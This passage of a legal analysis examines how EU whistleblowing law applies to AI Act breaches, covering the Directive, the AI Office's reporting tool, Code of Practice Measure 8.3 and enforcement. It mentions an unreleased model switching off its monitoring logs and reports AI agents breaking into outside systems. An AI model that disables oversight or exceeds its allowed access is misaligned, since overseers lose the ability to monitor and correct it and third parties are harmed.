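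Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026 but sets no deadline for national legislation. If its only effect on that date were to put some states behind on legislation, it would do little to protect workers in those states.

The first argument against immediate effect is the Directive's wording. Even if a court applies Article 8 word for word to AI Act reports, the article places a duty only on member states, and adding a law to the list of those whose breaches can be reported does not change that. Article 87 also specifies no consequence, unlike the regulation in *Viamex*, which itself provided that exporters who broke the transport rules would lose a payment they had applied for.

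The AI Act's drafters were explicit when they wanted to bind companies through another directive. Article 53, for example, refers to the EU's copyright directive in a provision that sets out what providers must do, whereas Article 87 mentions neither providers nor employers.

Recital 172 also lacks the DMA's statement about national transposition. This omission deserves little weight, because the DMA included that statement to explain a change to the Annex, and the AI Act makes no such change.

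Another objection is that the Directive leaves many choices to the member states, such as whether companies must accept anonymous reports and which authority is competent. In *Monte Arcosu* (2001), the Court held that people could not rely on provisions of a regulation that left such choices to a state if the state had not yet made them. But every member state has already made these choices in its whistleblowing law, which may lack only the AI Act in its list of covered laws.

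Whether Article 87 has immediate effect probably depends on which part of the Directive is at issue. The argument that it does is good for protection from retaliation, because the ban and the reversed burden of proof are precise and national courts already apply them to other reports. The argument is reasonable but less certain for the duties to acknowledge reports, follow up and give feedback. It almost certainly fails for criminal penalties, because the Court held in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that a directive cannot by itself create or increase anyone's criminal liability, and the AI Act's one-sentence reference to the Directive is a poor basis for a conviction.

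Suppose an engineer works in a state whose whistleblowing statute covers only a closed list of laws, and the AI Act is not on it. In September 2026 the engineer reports a breach of Article 55 through the employer's channel, and the compliance department replies that its whistleblowing procedure does not cover AI. In November the company dismisses the engineer.

The engineer's lawyer would probably begin with the national statute. Courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows, so they might read an entry such as product safety broadly enough to cover the engineer's concern. If not, the lawyer can rely on Article 87 directly and cite *Viamex*. The national court could then refer the question to the Court of Justice, which often takes more than a year to answer. If the engineer lost, they might still have a claim against the state, because *Francovich* (1991)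 makes states liable for certain losses caused by their failure to implement a directive properly.

The hypothetical group with subsidiaries in Dublin, Paris and Munich does not face this problem, because the Irish and French definitions were already broad enough and Germany has amended its list. The dispute matters in states where the list is closed and out of date. Koivula and Koch warned in 2025 that some states might lag behind. A provider can settle the matter for its own staff by naming the AI Act in its whistleblowing policy in every country, which costs almost nothing if it already has a channel.

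### Weak cybersecurity in a model with systemic risk

Article 87 refers to "infringements", whereas the Directive refers to "breaches", which also include conduct that obeys a rule but defeats its purpose. Article 87 probably covers such conduct too, because it applies the Directive as a whole, including its definitions. Koivula and Koch also consider the "spirit of the law" covered. An employer might still argue, less convincingly, that the article covers only infringements in the strict sense. The difference matters little when a provider plainly breaks a rule, but it can decide less obvious cases.

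Cybersecurity concerns are usually clearly reportable. Suppose a provider keeps a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a server from which 600 employees could copy them unnoticed. An engineer can report this under Article 87 as a breach of the cybersecurity duty in Article 55.

A list of 600 people with access and the absence of any download alerts give the engineer reasonable grounds for suspicion, even without proof that anyone has stolen anything. The provider may have other safeguards that the engineer cannot see, and a court may conclude that the security was adequate. The Directive still protects the engineer if the belief was reasonable on the information available at the time.

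The same applies to whether the model carries systemic risk. Suppose the engineer estimates from the hardware and the length of the training run that the company used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure is 9 × 10^24. The model is then below the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk, and Article 55 may not apply to it. A careful estimate would still give the engineer reasonable grounds for the report.

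A potential breach is reportable only if it is very likely to occur. If the company has approved a plan to move the weights next month to a data centre without access controls, the engineer can report it now. A colleague's remark that managers are considering cheaper data centres would not be enough.

The provider might also secure the released model but leave on an open server a copy saved shortly before training ended. That copy would be almost as useful to a thief, so leaving it unprotected would defeat the purpose of Article 55, even if the article protects only the version on the market, as the provider could argue.

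The engineer could hand over the access list but not the weights, because the weights are not needed to reveal the breach. If the evidence comes from a classified defence project, the rules on classified information still apply under Article 3 of the Directive.

### Dangerous behaviour in a model that only the company uses

Suppose a provider uses an unreleased model to write and run its own software. An engineer discovers that the model has switched off the logs staff use to monitor it, and that managers know but keep using the model. The AI Act addresses this kind of danger. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. It is less clear whether the Act applies to this model.

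Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One way to reconcile them is to apply Article 55 only to models that the provider places on the market, but to require the risk assessment for those models to cover their development too. On this reading, a model that never reaches the market creates no duty under Article 55, however it behaves.

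Other facts could still bring the engineer's report within Article 87:

- **The model is already on the market.** If customers use the same model, Article 55 applies, and the company's internal use is merely where the problem came to light.
- **A product depends on it.** Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use can then count as placing the model on the market. This could be so if the unreleased model checks every request that customers send to the company's chatbot.
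- **The company is about to release it.** If the launch is in January and managers have decided to leave the incident out of the risk assessment, a breach is very likely. If the company has no plans to release the model, it is not.

The reasonable-grounds requirement helps the engineer here because it also covers the belief that the matter falls within the Directive. The law on internal use is unsettled, so an engineer who knows that customers' requests pass through the model has good reason to think that the AI Act applies, even if a court later disagrees. That belief would be much harder to justify for a two-week experiment on an isolated computer.

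An engineer might also suspect that the company is keeping the model internal to avoid Article 55. Doing so probably does not by itself defeat the purpose of the law, because a company may normally avoid the rules on selling a product by not selling it, and the legislators deliberately excluded research. The argument that it does defeat the law's purpose is stronger if the company calls the model a research prototype while selling software that only this model could have produced.

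If none of this applies, Article 87 does not cover the report, however dangerous the model's behaviour. This is a serious weakness, because outsiders have almost no chance of noticing a problem with a model they cannot use. The engineer would have to rely on another EU law or a broader national one, such as the French statute, which covers threats to the public interest.

### A broken safety promise that no law requires

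Many developers publish safety frameworks in which they promise to take certain precautions as their models become more capable. Suppose a provider promises in its framework to get an outside review before every major release, but managers skip the review to meet a launch date. The AI Act does not itself require an outside review, so the provider has broken its promise but may not have broken the law.

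A company that breaks a promise in its own policy does not by itself commit a breach under the Directive, because the policy is not an EU rule. If the promise also appears in the Code of Practice, breaking it is still not automatically an infringement of the AI Act, because the Code is voluntary, though it may be evidence of one.

But a broken promise may also involve a breach of a legal duty. If the outside review was the only test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the provider may not have evaluated the model properly under Article 55. If the provider told the AI Office that the review had taken place, it may have supplied false information, for which the AI Act provides fines. And if it advertised the review to consumers, it may have broken the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading claims about tests on a product. That directive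 is listed in the Annex, so someone who reported the advertising would be protected even without Article 87.

Whether the engineer has reasonable grounds therefore depends on what the engineer believed when reporting. An engineer may reasonably believe that the company relied on the outside review to meet its duties under Article 55, even if its other tests later prove sufficient. An engineer who writes that the release was legal but dishonest has described a matter outside the Directive. Both might be reporting the same events, so it makes sense to get advice on the relevant legal duty before writing the report.

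If the engineer learns that managers intend to skip the review and that no other test will replace it, the engineer can report a potential breach of Article 55 before the launch.

The company might instead delete the promise from its framework the day before the launch. It would then have kept to its own rules, and companies may lawfully change their policies. But the engineer might have a message in which a manager proposes the deletion because the reviewers would probably find a dangerous capability. The company would then be assessing risks while making sure it missed one, which defeats the purpose of Article 55. Without such evidence, the engineer would struggle to show more than a change of policy.

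The AI Office invites reports on a wider range of concerns than Article 87 covers, including, as quoted by AIWI, "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A broken safety promise could easily fit that description, but a report does not fall within the Directive merely because the office accepts it. An engineer whose concern fits only the wider wording would still depend on confidentiality, national law or the employer's own policy for protection.

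## The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office takes reports from insiders through a website that the Commission opened on 24 November 2025. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech wrote in its response to the launch, *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, that it had previously been unclear whether insiders could safely raise concerns about the most powerful models with the office.

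### Who may use the tool and who reads the reports

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a company whose AI systems the AI Office supervises. The Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), mentions current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of management or supervisory boards. AIWI adds suppliers. The quoted list omits job applicants and trainees, whom the Directive protects, but "professionally connected" is broad enough to include them.

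Reports can concern model providers' duties as well as banned uses of AI, the transparency rules and the rules for high-risk systems, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. They can read updates and answer the AI Office's questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. For example, an engineer at a provider could report a missing safety test, and the office could ask which version of the model the report concerned without learning who the engineer is.

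According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Commission on drafting these policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify the safeguards in practice. The software probably comes from a contractor. PPC Land's trade-press article *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the office's separate complaint form carries the copyright notice of the software company EQS Group. The whistleblower tool runs on the same web domain as that form.

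The Commission already had a similar tool for the Digital Markets Act, and that tool also accepts anonymous reports. In AIWI's view, the AI Office went further by voluntarily adopting the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities.

### How long the office has to reply

Pingen writes that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, while AIWI gives seven days. Neither quotes the Commission's wording, so the deadline is uncertain, but seven working days is more likely because someone summarising the rule is more likely to drop the word "working" than to add it. Pingen also gives the next deadline in working days, which supports this reading. The office has fourteen working days to say whether it is competent to handle the case. Feedback on follow-up is due within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

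For a report sent on Monday 7 September 2026, the acknowledgment would be due by 14 or 16 September, depending on the version. The office would have until 25 September to say whether it is competent. If the longer periods run from the day of the report, feedback would be due by 7 December, or by 7 March 2027 in an exceptional case.

A limit of seven working days is longer than the seven days that Article 11 of the Directive normally gives national authorities. The Directive does not bind the AI Office, so a whistleblower could not enforce the Office's time limits under Article 11. They could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies but cannot issue binding orders.

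### Protection for people who report to an EU body

Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report to an EU institution, body, office or agency "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". An engineer who writes to the AI Office therefore needs the usual reasonable grounds and doesn't have to tell the employer first. If the employer retaliates, the engineer can sue in a national court, which applies the reversed burden of proof. The AI Office cannot reinstate anyone or award compensation.

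The article does not require a particular form. An engineer who sends the same information to the AI Office by letter should have the same protection as one who uses the tool, though without the secure inbox.

It is less clear whether a report to the AI Office counts as the external report that Article 15(1)(a) requires before someone goes to the press. Article 5 defines external reporting as reporting to a competent authority, and a competent authority as a national one. On a literal reading, an engineer who reported only to the AI Office has not yet reported externally. A court might well reject that reading, since Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as people who report externally, and only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The engineer can avoid the problem by also sending the report to the national authority.

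Anonymity also has a legal disadvantage. The presumption of retaliation applies only once the worker proves that they made a report. An engineer who reported anonymously would have to show that the report was theirs, and the login to the secure inbox and a dated copy would help. The employer could then reply that it did not know who made the report and so cannot have dismissed the engineer for it. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but a worker whose employer already suspects them may be safer if they can show that the employer knew who made the report.

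### Two other ways to complain to the AI Office

The AI Office also runs a complaint form and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Neither is anonymous.

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider, or to a company using an AI system that the office supervises | General-purpose models and the AI systems that the office supervises |
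| Complaint form (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Only AI systems that the office supervises |
| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies whose AI systems are built on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider |

The complaint form covers complaints about, for example, a chatbot made by the company that developed the underlying model, or an AI system built into a very large online platform. The European Commission expressly excludes complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An engineer who used the form to report incomplete model documentation would give up their anonymity to make a complaint that the form does not cover.

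The downstream channel does cover those articles. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company emails a signed form explaining why it qualifies and giving reasons for its complaint. PPC Land found in the privacy statement that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and that the parties concerned can see the file when exercising their rights of defence. A company that depends on a provider's model may therefore hesitate to complain about that provider.

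An outside researcher or campaign group that suspects a breach of Article 55 can write to the Commission, but none of the three routes suits them. The only routes tailored to such a breach are for insiders and business customers.

### What employers must tell their staff

The tool is the main way for a model provider's staff to report to the AI Office, so it belongs in the information on external reporting procedures that Article 9(1)(g) requires. A reader can check whether a provider's whistleblowing policy mentions it.

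A good policy would link to the tool and explain that staff can use it anonymously and without reporting internally first. Telling staff that they "may also contact the relevant regulators" would not be enough, because it describes no procedure. Naming the AI Office without explaining how to reach it is only a little better. If a provider last revised its policy before 24 November 2025, the policy cannot mention the tool and is probably out of date.

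A company whose published policy omits the information is not necessarily in breach, since it may provide the information on its intranet. A provider's parent company in San Francisco does not have the duty.

Naming the tool in an employer's own policy could reassure staff that they are allowed to use it, particularly at a company with strict confidentiality agreements. One employee of a leading AI company told AIWI in a survey that a dedicated channel would be valuable if people could "feel certain that sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate".

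### Whether an outside route improves internal channels

AIWI expects the tool to push companies to make their own channels safer and more independent, because a company would rather hear about a missing safety test from its own engineer than from the AI Office. If the engineer can go to the office at any time, the company has to give them a reason to report internally first, by protecting people who report and acting on what they say.

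*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing by the US law firm Debevoise, gives similar advice. It warns of growing external reporting about AI and recommends rapid, well-documented internal investigations and training on whistleblower protection. The briefing is not evidence that companies follow this advice or that their channels improve as a result. The pressure on companies is also likely to be greater in the United States, where insiders can earn money by reporting to some authorities.

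A company could also respond by letting fewer people see its safety test results. That would lower the risk of an outside report without improving the internal channel.

### Evidence from thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to work out how to design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources to answer 58 questions about the person, the organisation and the reporting process. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range. For example, they put the share of whistleblowers who suffered retaliation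 at 57 to 67 percent, because 17 of the 30 certainly did and another three may have.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Made the first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made the last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
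| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The figures on first and last reports matter most for internal channels. Half of these people went to their own organisation first, which gave it a chance to deal with the problem before an outsider heard of it. Earlier research that did not concentrate on famous cases also found a move towards outside recipients, so this pattern is more credible than it would be from a sample of 30 alone.

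Other figures are less reliable because the lists contain well-known people whose reports succeeded. Beri and Baker think the sample understates how many whistleblowers want anonymity, since an anonymous source makes a less memorable story. The share who suffered retaliation may be too high, because a dismissal helps make a case famous. About three quarters of the cases are American. The study also cannot show what would have persuaded people who stayed silent to report.

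Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips, protect them with strong cybersecurity, have enough staff, publicise itself and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report. They also want a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who are threatened, and rewards paid out of high fines. These proposals are sensible, but the study supports them only indirectly because it did not compare offices that had such features with offices that lacked them.

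The AI Office's tool already offers anonymity, encryption and, according to AIWI, some advice on the reporting process. The Directive adds a ban on retaliation, but many staff outside the EU cannot rely on it.

The AI Office pays no rewards, which is its biggest departure from the recommendations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions. The same share of a €15 million fine under the AI Act would give an insider €1.5 million to €4.5 million, enough to make up for some lost careers. Only four people in the sample used procedures that could have paid them, so the case for rewards rests mostly on economic models and experiments that Beri and Baker cite. They answer the common objection that money attracts false reports by arguing that such reports do little harm if the office rarely acts on them, which again depends on having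 enough staff. In France, an insider who received a reward could also lose the protection of the national whistleblowing law.

To encourage staff outside the EU, AIWI points out that 20 percent of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. The AI Office's lack of rewards also weakens this comparison. The SEC's whistleblowers had a chance of a large payment to weigh against the risk, while an engineer in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office can only hope that it will keep their identity secret and act on the report.

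### An unknown number of reports

A year after the launch, the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received, how many concerned general-purpose models or how often the office met its time limits. The statistics that the Directive requires cover national authorities, so they do not include these figures.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nothing public indicates whether a whistleblower prompted any of them. The office has good reason not to discuss individual cases, since a provider that knew of a tip might look for its source. Publishing a yearly total of such cases would carry little of that risk and would help ease the doubt, common in Beri and Baker's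 sample, that anyone acts on reports.

Without a total, it is also hard to judge whether three people are enough to receive the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and has 30 to 50 people to sift them, a team that critics call severely understaffed, according to Beri and Baker. That is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. At that rate, the AI Office's three recipients could read 1,500 to 2,500 reports a year, probably far more than the AI industry will send. Investigating even a few dozen complaints about model evaluations would take much longer than reading them, and that work would fall to the office's small group of safety specialists.

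AI workers can also report unsafe conduct through a confidential portal that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, opened in September 2026 (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). A provider with staff on both sides of the Atlantic may therefore have to explain several external reporting channels, with different rules on who can use them and what protection they offer.

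## The Code of Practice and the AI Office's power to ask for evidence

The AI Office cannot fine a provider merely for having no internal channel or for acknowledging a report late. Article 88 of the AI Act lets the Commission enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, but Article 87, on whistleblowing, is in a different chapter. National authorities and courts are responsible for enforcing the duties to run a channel and answer reports.

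The office does have indirect leverage over providers of models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires these companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and according to the European Commission, most of them have signed the Code of Practice as their way of doing so. Measure 8.3 of the Code partly covers whether staff can raise concerns, and the AI Office can ask a signatory for evidence that it follows the measure.

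### Measure 8.3 and its seven indicators

Measure 8.3 belongs to the Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The measure's binding sentence, as reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

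The measure then gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Risk assessors have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge the risks without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
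- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on the reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance on its website.
- The company does not retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risks from its models, or give it to authorities, with reasonable grounds to believe that it is true.

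The last four concern people who speak up, but none of the seven is a separate duty. Measure 8.3 calls them "examples of indicators" and joins them with "and/or", so a signatory may rely on some of them, or on something not listed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise presents telling employees about the whistleblower policy as one example of a healthy risk culture. Measures 8.1 and 8.2 use stricter wording. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for systemic risk, presumes compliance only if a signatory does "all of the following". Measure 8.2 lists resources that a company's allocation "will include", and the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum.

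A signatory could therefore drop its yearly notice to staff without breaking the Code. A signatory that met none of the seven indicators would have to show that it promotes a healthy risk culture in some other way, and it is hard to think of a convincing one. Dismissing an engineer for going to the AI Office would be hard to reconcile with the binding sentence, even if the survey results were good.

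The non-retaliation indicator covers people who publish information or take it to authorities, but not those who report only to the company. If managers demote an engineer for using the internal channel, the AI Office would have to argue instead that the company had not acted appropriately on the report, or that staff could no longer feel comfortable raising concerns.

The indicator about active use of channels is also hard to apply, because a company that received no reports last year may have had no problems, or its staff may have been afraid to report them. An anonymous survey can help tell these apart, so the two indicators are more useful together.

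The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines this part of the Code. It describes promoting a healthy risk culture as a requirement of Measure 8.3. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of all three measures, compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends priorities for each. But it concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and covers Measure 8.3 "in less depth". Only Measure 8.1 gets a detailed checklist, so providers have one for assigning responsibility for risk but nothing comparable for their reporting channels.

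Published safety frameworks suggest that providers would benefit from an internal whistleblowing channel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 providers' documents and found that 8 got 10 percent or less on its risk-culture criterion. Commitments to a culture in which staff speak up varied widely. The scores measure only what companies had written down, so a company with a short framework may still treat its staff well.

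### How non-retaliation became an example

Earlier drafts of the Code were much more specific. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, contained a separate commitment on whistleblowing. Signatories with more than 50 employees would have committed to running channels in line with the Directive, and the draft restated the Directive's deadlines of seven days and three months. Every internal channel was also to accept both written and oral reports, which went beyond the Directive.

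The draft also proposed performance indicators, including a way to report anonymously and a record of how quickly the company first responded and then acted. The AI Office could then have asked for response times as evidence of compliance with the Code.

According to the draft's explanatory note, stakeholders had asked for the Code to include the Directive's most important obligations. The commitment's stated purpose was to fulfil signatories' "obligations under Article 87". This wording implies that the article puts duties on companies, which is still disputed.

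By March 2025 little of this remained. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), signatories committed not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers at least once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such information. The drafters had dropped performance indicators throughout the Code in favour of what they called sharper reporting commitments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the whistleblower protections as "seemingly stripped back". This was fair about internal channels, although non-retaliation was still a separate commitment.

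The final Code of July 2025 no longer has a separate commitment on the subject.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Part of the commitment | Not in the commitment | Example of an indicator |
| Seven days and three months | Restated | Not in the commitment | Absent |
| Non-retaliation | Part of the commitment | Separate commitment | Example of an indicator |
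| Telling staff | About the AI Office's mailbox | About the mailbox, every year | About the company's own policy, every year, as an example |
| Record of response times | Proposed indicator | Dropped | Absent |

The final Code's wording on retaliation covers more people and more conduct than the third draft's. The draft protected "any worker" who informed an authority, while the final Code refers to "any person" with information from work done for the signatory, and also covers publishing that information. But an engineer deciding whether to contact the AI Office would probably have preferred the draft's narrower commitment, because it would have bound the company.

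In a statement published with the final text, the chairs did not explain the change, but they mentioned "challenging legal constraints" and listed whistleblower protection among the gaps that other EU laws would need to fill. A likely reason is that the Code can only set out how providers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, while the Directive governs reporting channels. The chairs recommended that the AI Office open its own channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights for whistleblowers as under the national channels. The office opened a whistleblower tool that November.

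According to a recital in the final Code, Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the Directive and national law. A Dublin company with 300 workers and no internal reporting channel therefore cannot use good survey results as a defence.

### What the Code and the Directive each cover

| | Measure 8.3 | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, wherever they are based | Most companies in the EU with 50 or more workers |
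| Subject | Systemic risks, even if nobody has broken a law | Breaches of the EU laws it covers |
| Deadlines for replying | None | Seven days to acknowledge, three months for feedback |
| Remedy after a dismissal | None for the individual | A claim in a national court, with the burden of proof reversed |
| Enforcement | The AI Office, indirectly through Article 55 | National authorities and courts |

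Suppose a company runs every test that the law requires on a model and judges the risk acceptable, but an engineer believes the model could help someone attack a power grid. The engineer does not suspect a breach, so the Directive probably doesn't cover a report of this concern. Under the Code, however, a healthy risk culture should allow the engineer to challenge the company's judgement.

If a colleague reports that the provider never published the summary of its training content, the Directive covers the report because the omission infringes Article 53. The company therefore has to reply on time. Measure 8.3 is of little relevance here, because a missing summary is not normally a systemic risk.

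The Code also has a wider geographical reach than the Directive. The Directive gives safety researchers at a San Francisco parent company no internal channel, but Measure 8.3 applies to the signatory as a whole, and its references to "staff" and "workers" are not limited to the EU. If all of a provider's testing takes place in California, the AI Office can still ask whether the testers feel able to raise concerns, although it could not get a dismissed tester reinstated.

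### From a broken promise to a fine

Failing to follow Measure 8.3 is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act, and signing the Code does not prove compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, notes that the Code "cannot discharge a duty".

The AI Office would therefore have to show that a poor risk culture left systemic risks unassessed or unmitigated, contrary to Article 55. The AI Act gives the Office four powers to build such a case or act on it, some more useful than others for examining an internal channel.

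Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A request could cover the whistleblowing policy, survey results and the number of reports about systemic risks.

Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and "key decisions" in their systemic-risk work so that they can show the AI Office that they follow the chapter. They may compile this material when the Office asks for it. The measure does not mention reply times, so a company could truthfully answer that it has no such figures.

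The company should also leave out names, because the Directive's exception to confidentiality covers only national investigations and court proceedings, not requests from the AI Office.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Such a test provides little direct evidence about a reporting channel. But if it reveals a danger that staff had already reported, that raises the question of what the company did with their reports.

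Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of providers. It can also request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. It would be hard for the Commission to use these powers to order a provider to repair a reporting channel unless the channel's failure had contributed to the risk. However, if a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, such as answering every internal safety report within seven days, the Commission can make them binding under the AI Act.

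Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant rules, ignores a request for information, or gives a false or misleading answer. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, doubts that access to information is enough. Safety depends partly on judgements, such as when to stop testing, and Lena argues that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Measure 10.1 addresses part of this criticism by obliging signatories to track key decisions, but only if the AI Office knows which decisions to ask about. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance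 research organisation GovAI, similarly finds little visibility into how providers escalate and respond to worrying findings about biological risks. An engineer who saw that nobody acted on such a finding could tell the AI Office which record to request.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55.

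Accounts of the AI Office's requests do not mention risk culture or internal channels. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named cybersecurity, safety and copyright as subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she described requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The questionnaires do not appear to be public, so the questions on Article 55 could have included one about Measure 8.3, but the measure was evidently not a priority. This fits the expectation in Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) that the office would begin with safety and security problems common to all providers.

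The requests Virkkunen described in October came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such cases. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Such incidents would be a good reason to ask about internal reports, since a company's answer could show whether staff had foreseen the danger.

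### Time limits and access to the file

In October 2026 the Commission had draft rules on how it would conduct such cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

Suppose a provider's breach ended on 1 September 2026. If the Commission took no investigative step, it could impose a fine until September 2031. If it took such a step in March 2030, it would have until March 2035. But under Germany's three-year deletion rule, the records of an engineer's 2026 report might have been lawfully deleted by the time an investigation reached the Munich subsidiary in 2032. The AI Office would have to request the records early or rely on a copy that the engineer had sent it.

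The draft would also let model providers see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. If the file includes a whistleblower's report, managers who read it could guess from the details who wrote it. Outside lawyers are less likely to recognise an engineer from a description of one failed test, although the protection depends on what the lawyers are allowed to tell their client.

### Providers that did not sign

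Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing the Code in July 2025, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a summary page on the Code's drafting.

A provider that has not signed the Code has not promised to follow Measure 8.3 on risk culture, so the AI Office cannot ask it to prove that it does. The office can still ask how staff raise concerns if it needs the answer to assess compliance with Article 55. GovAI notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of alternative approaches, so a company without any way for staff to report risks should expect questions about it. The Directive applies whether or not a provider signs, so a non-signatory's Irish subsidiary with 50 or more workers still needs an internal reporting channel.

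### Too few people to ask everyone

When the chairs presented the final Code, they cited a group of AI experts in calling for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. The office had 40 safety staff. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold for systemic risk within a few years unless the Commission changed the threshold.

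The August requests alone drew replies from almost as many companies as the office has safety specialists. These specialists also have to assess incidents, test models and follow up whistleblowers' reports. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler, but this adds little capacity for checking how companies treat their staff. With so few people, the office is unlikely to examine a reporting channel unless an incident or a whistleblower gives it a reason.

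### Whether a late acknowledgment could become an AI Act matter

A late acknowledgment almost certainly does not infringe the AI Act by itself, because the seven-day limit comes from the Directive and Measure 8.3 contains no deadline. But lateness could matter under the AI Act in three situations.

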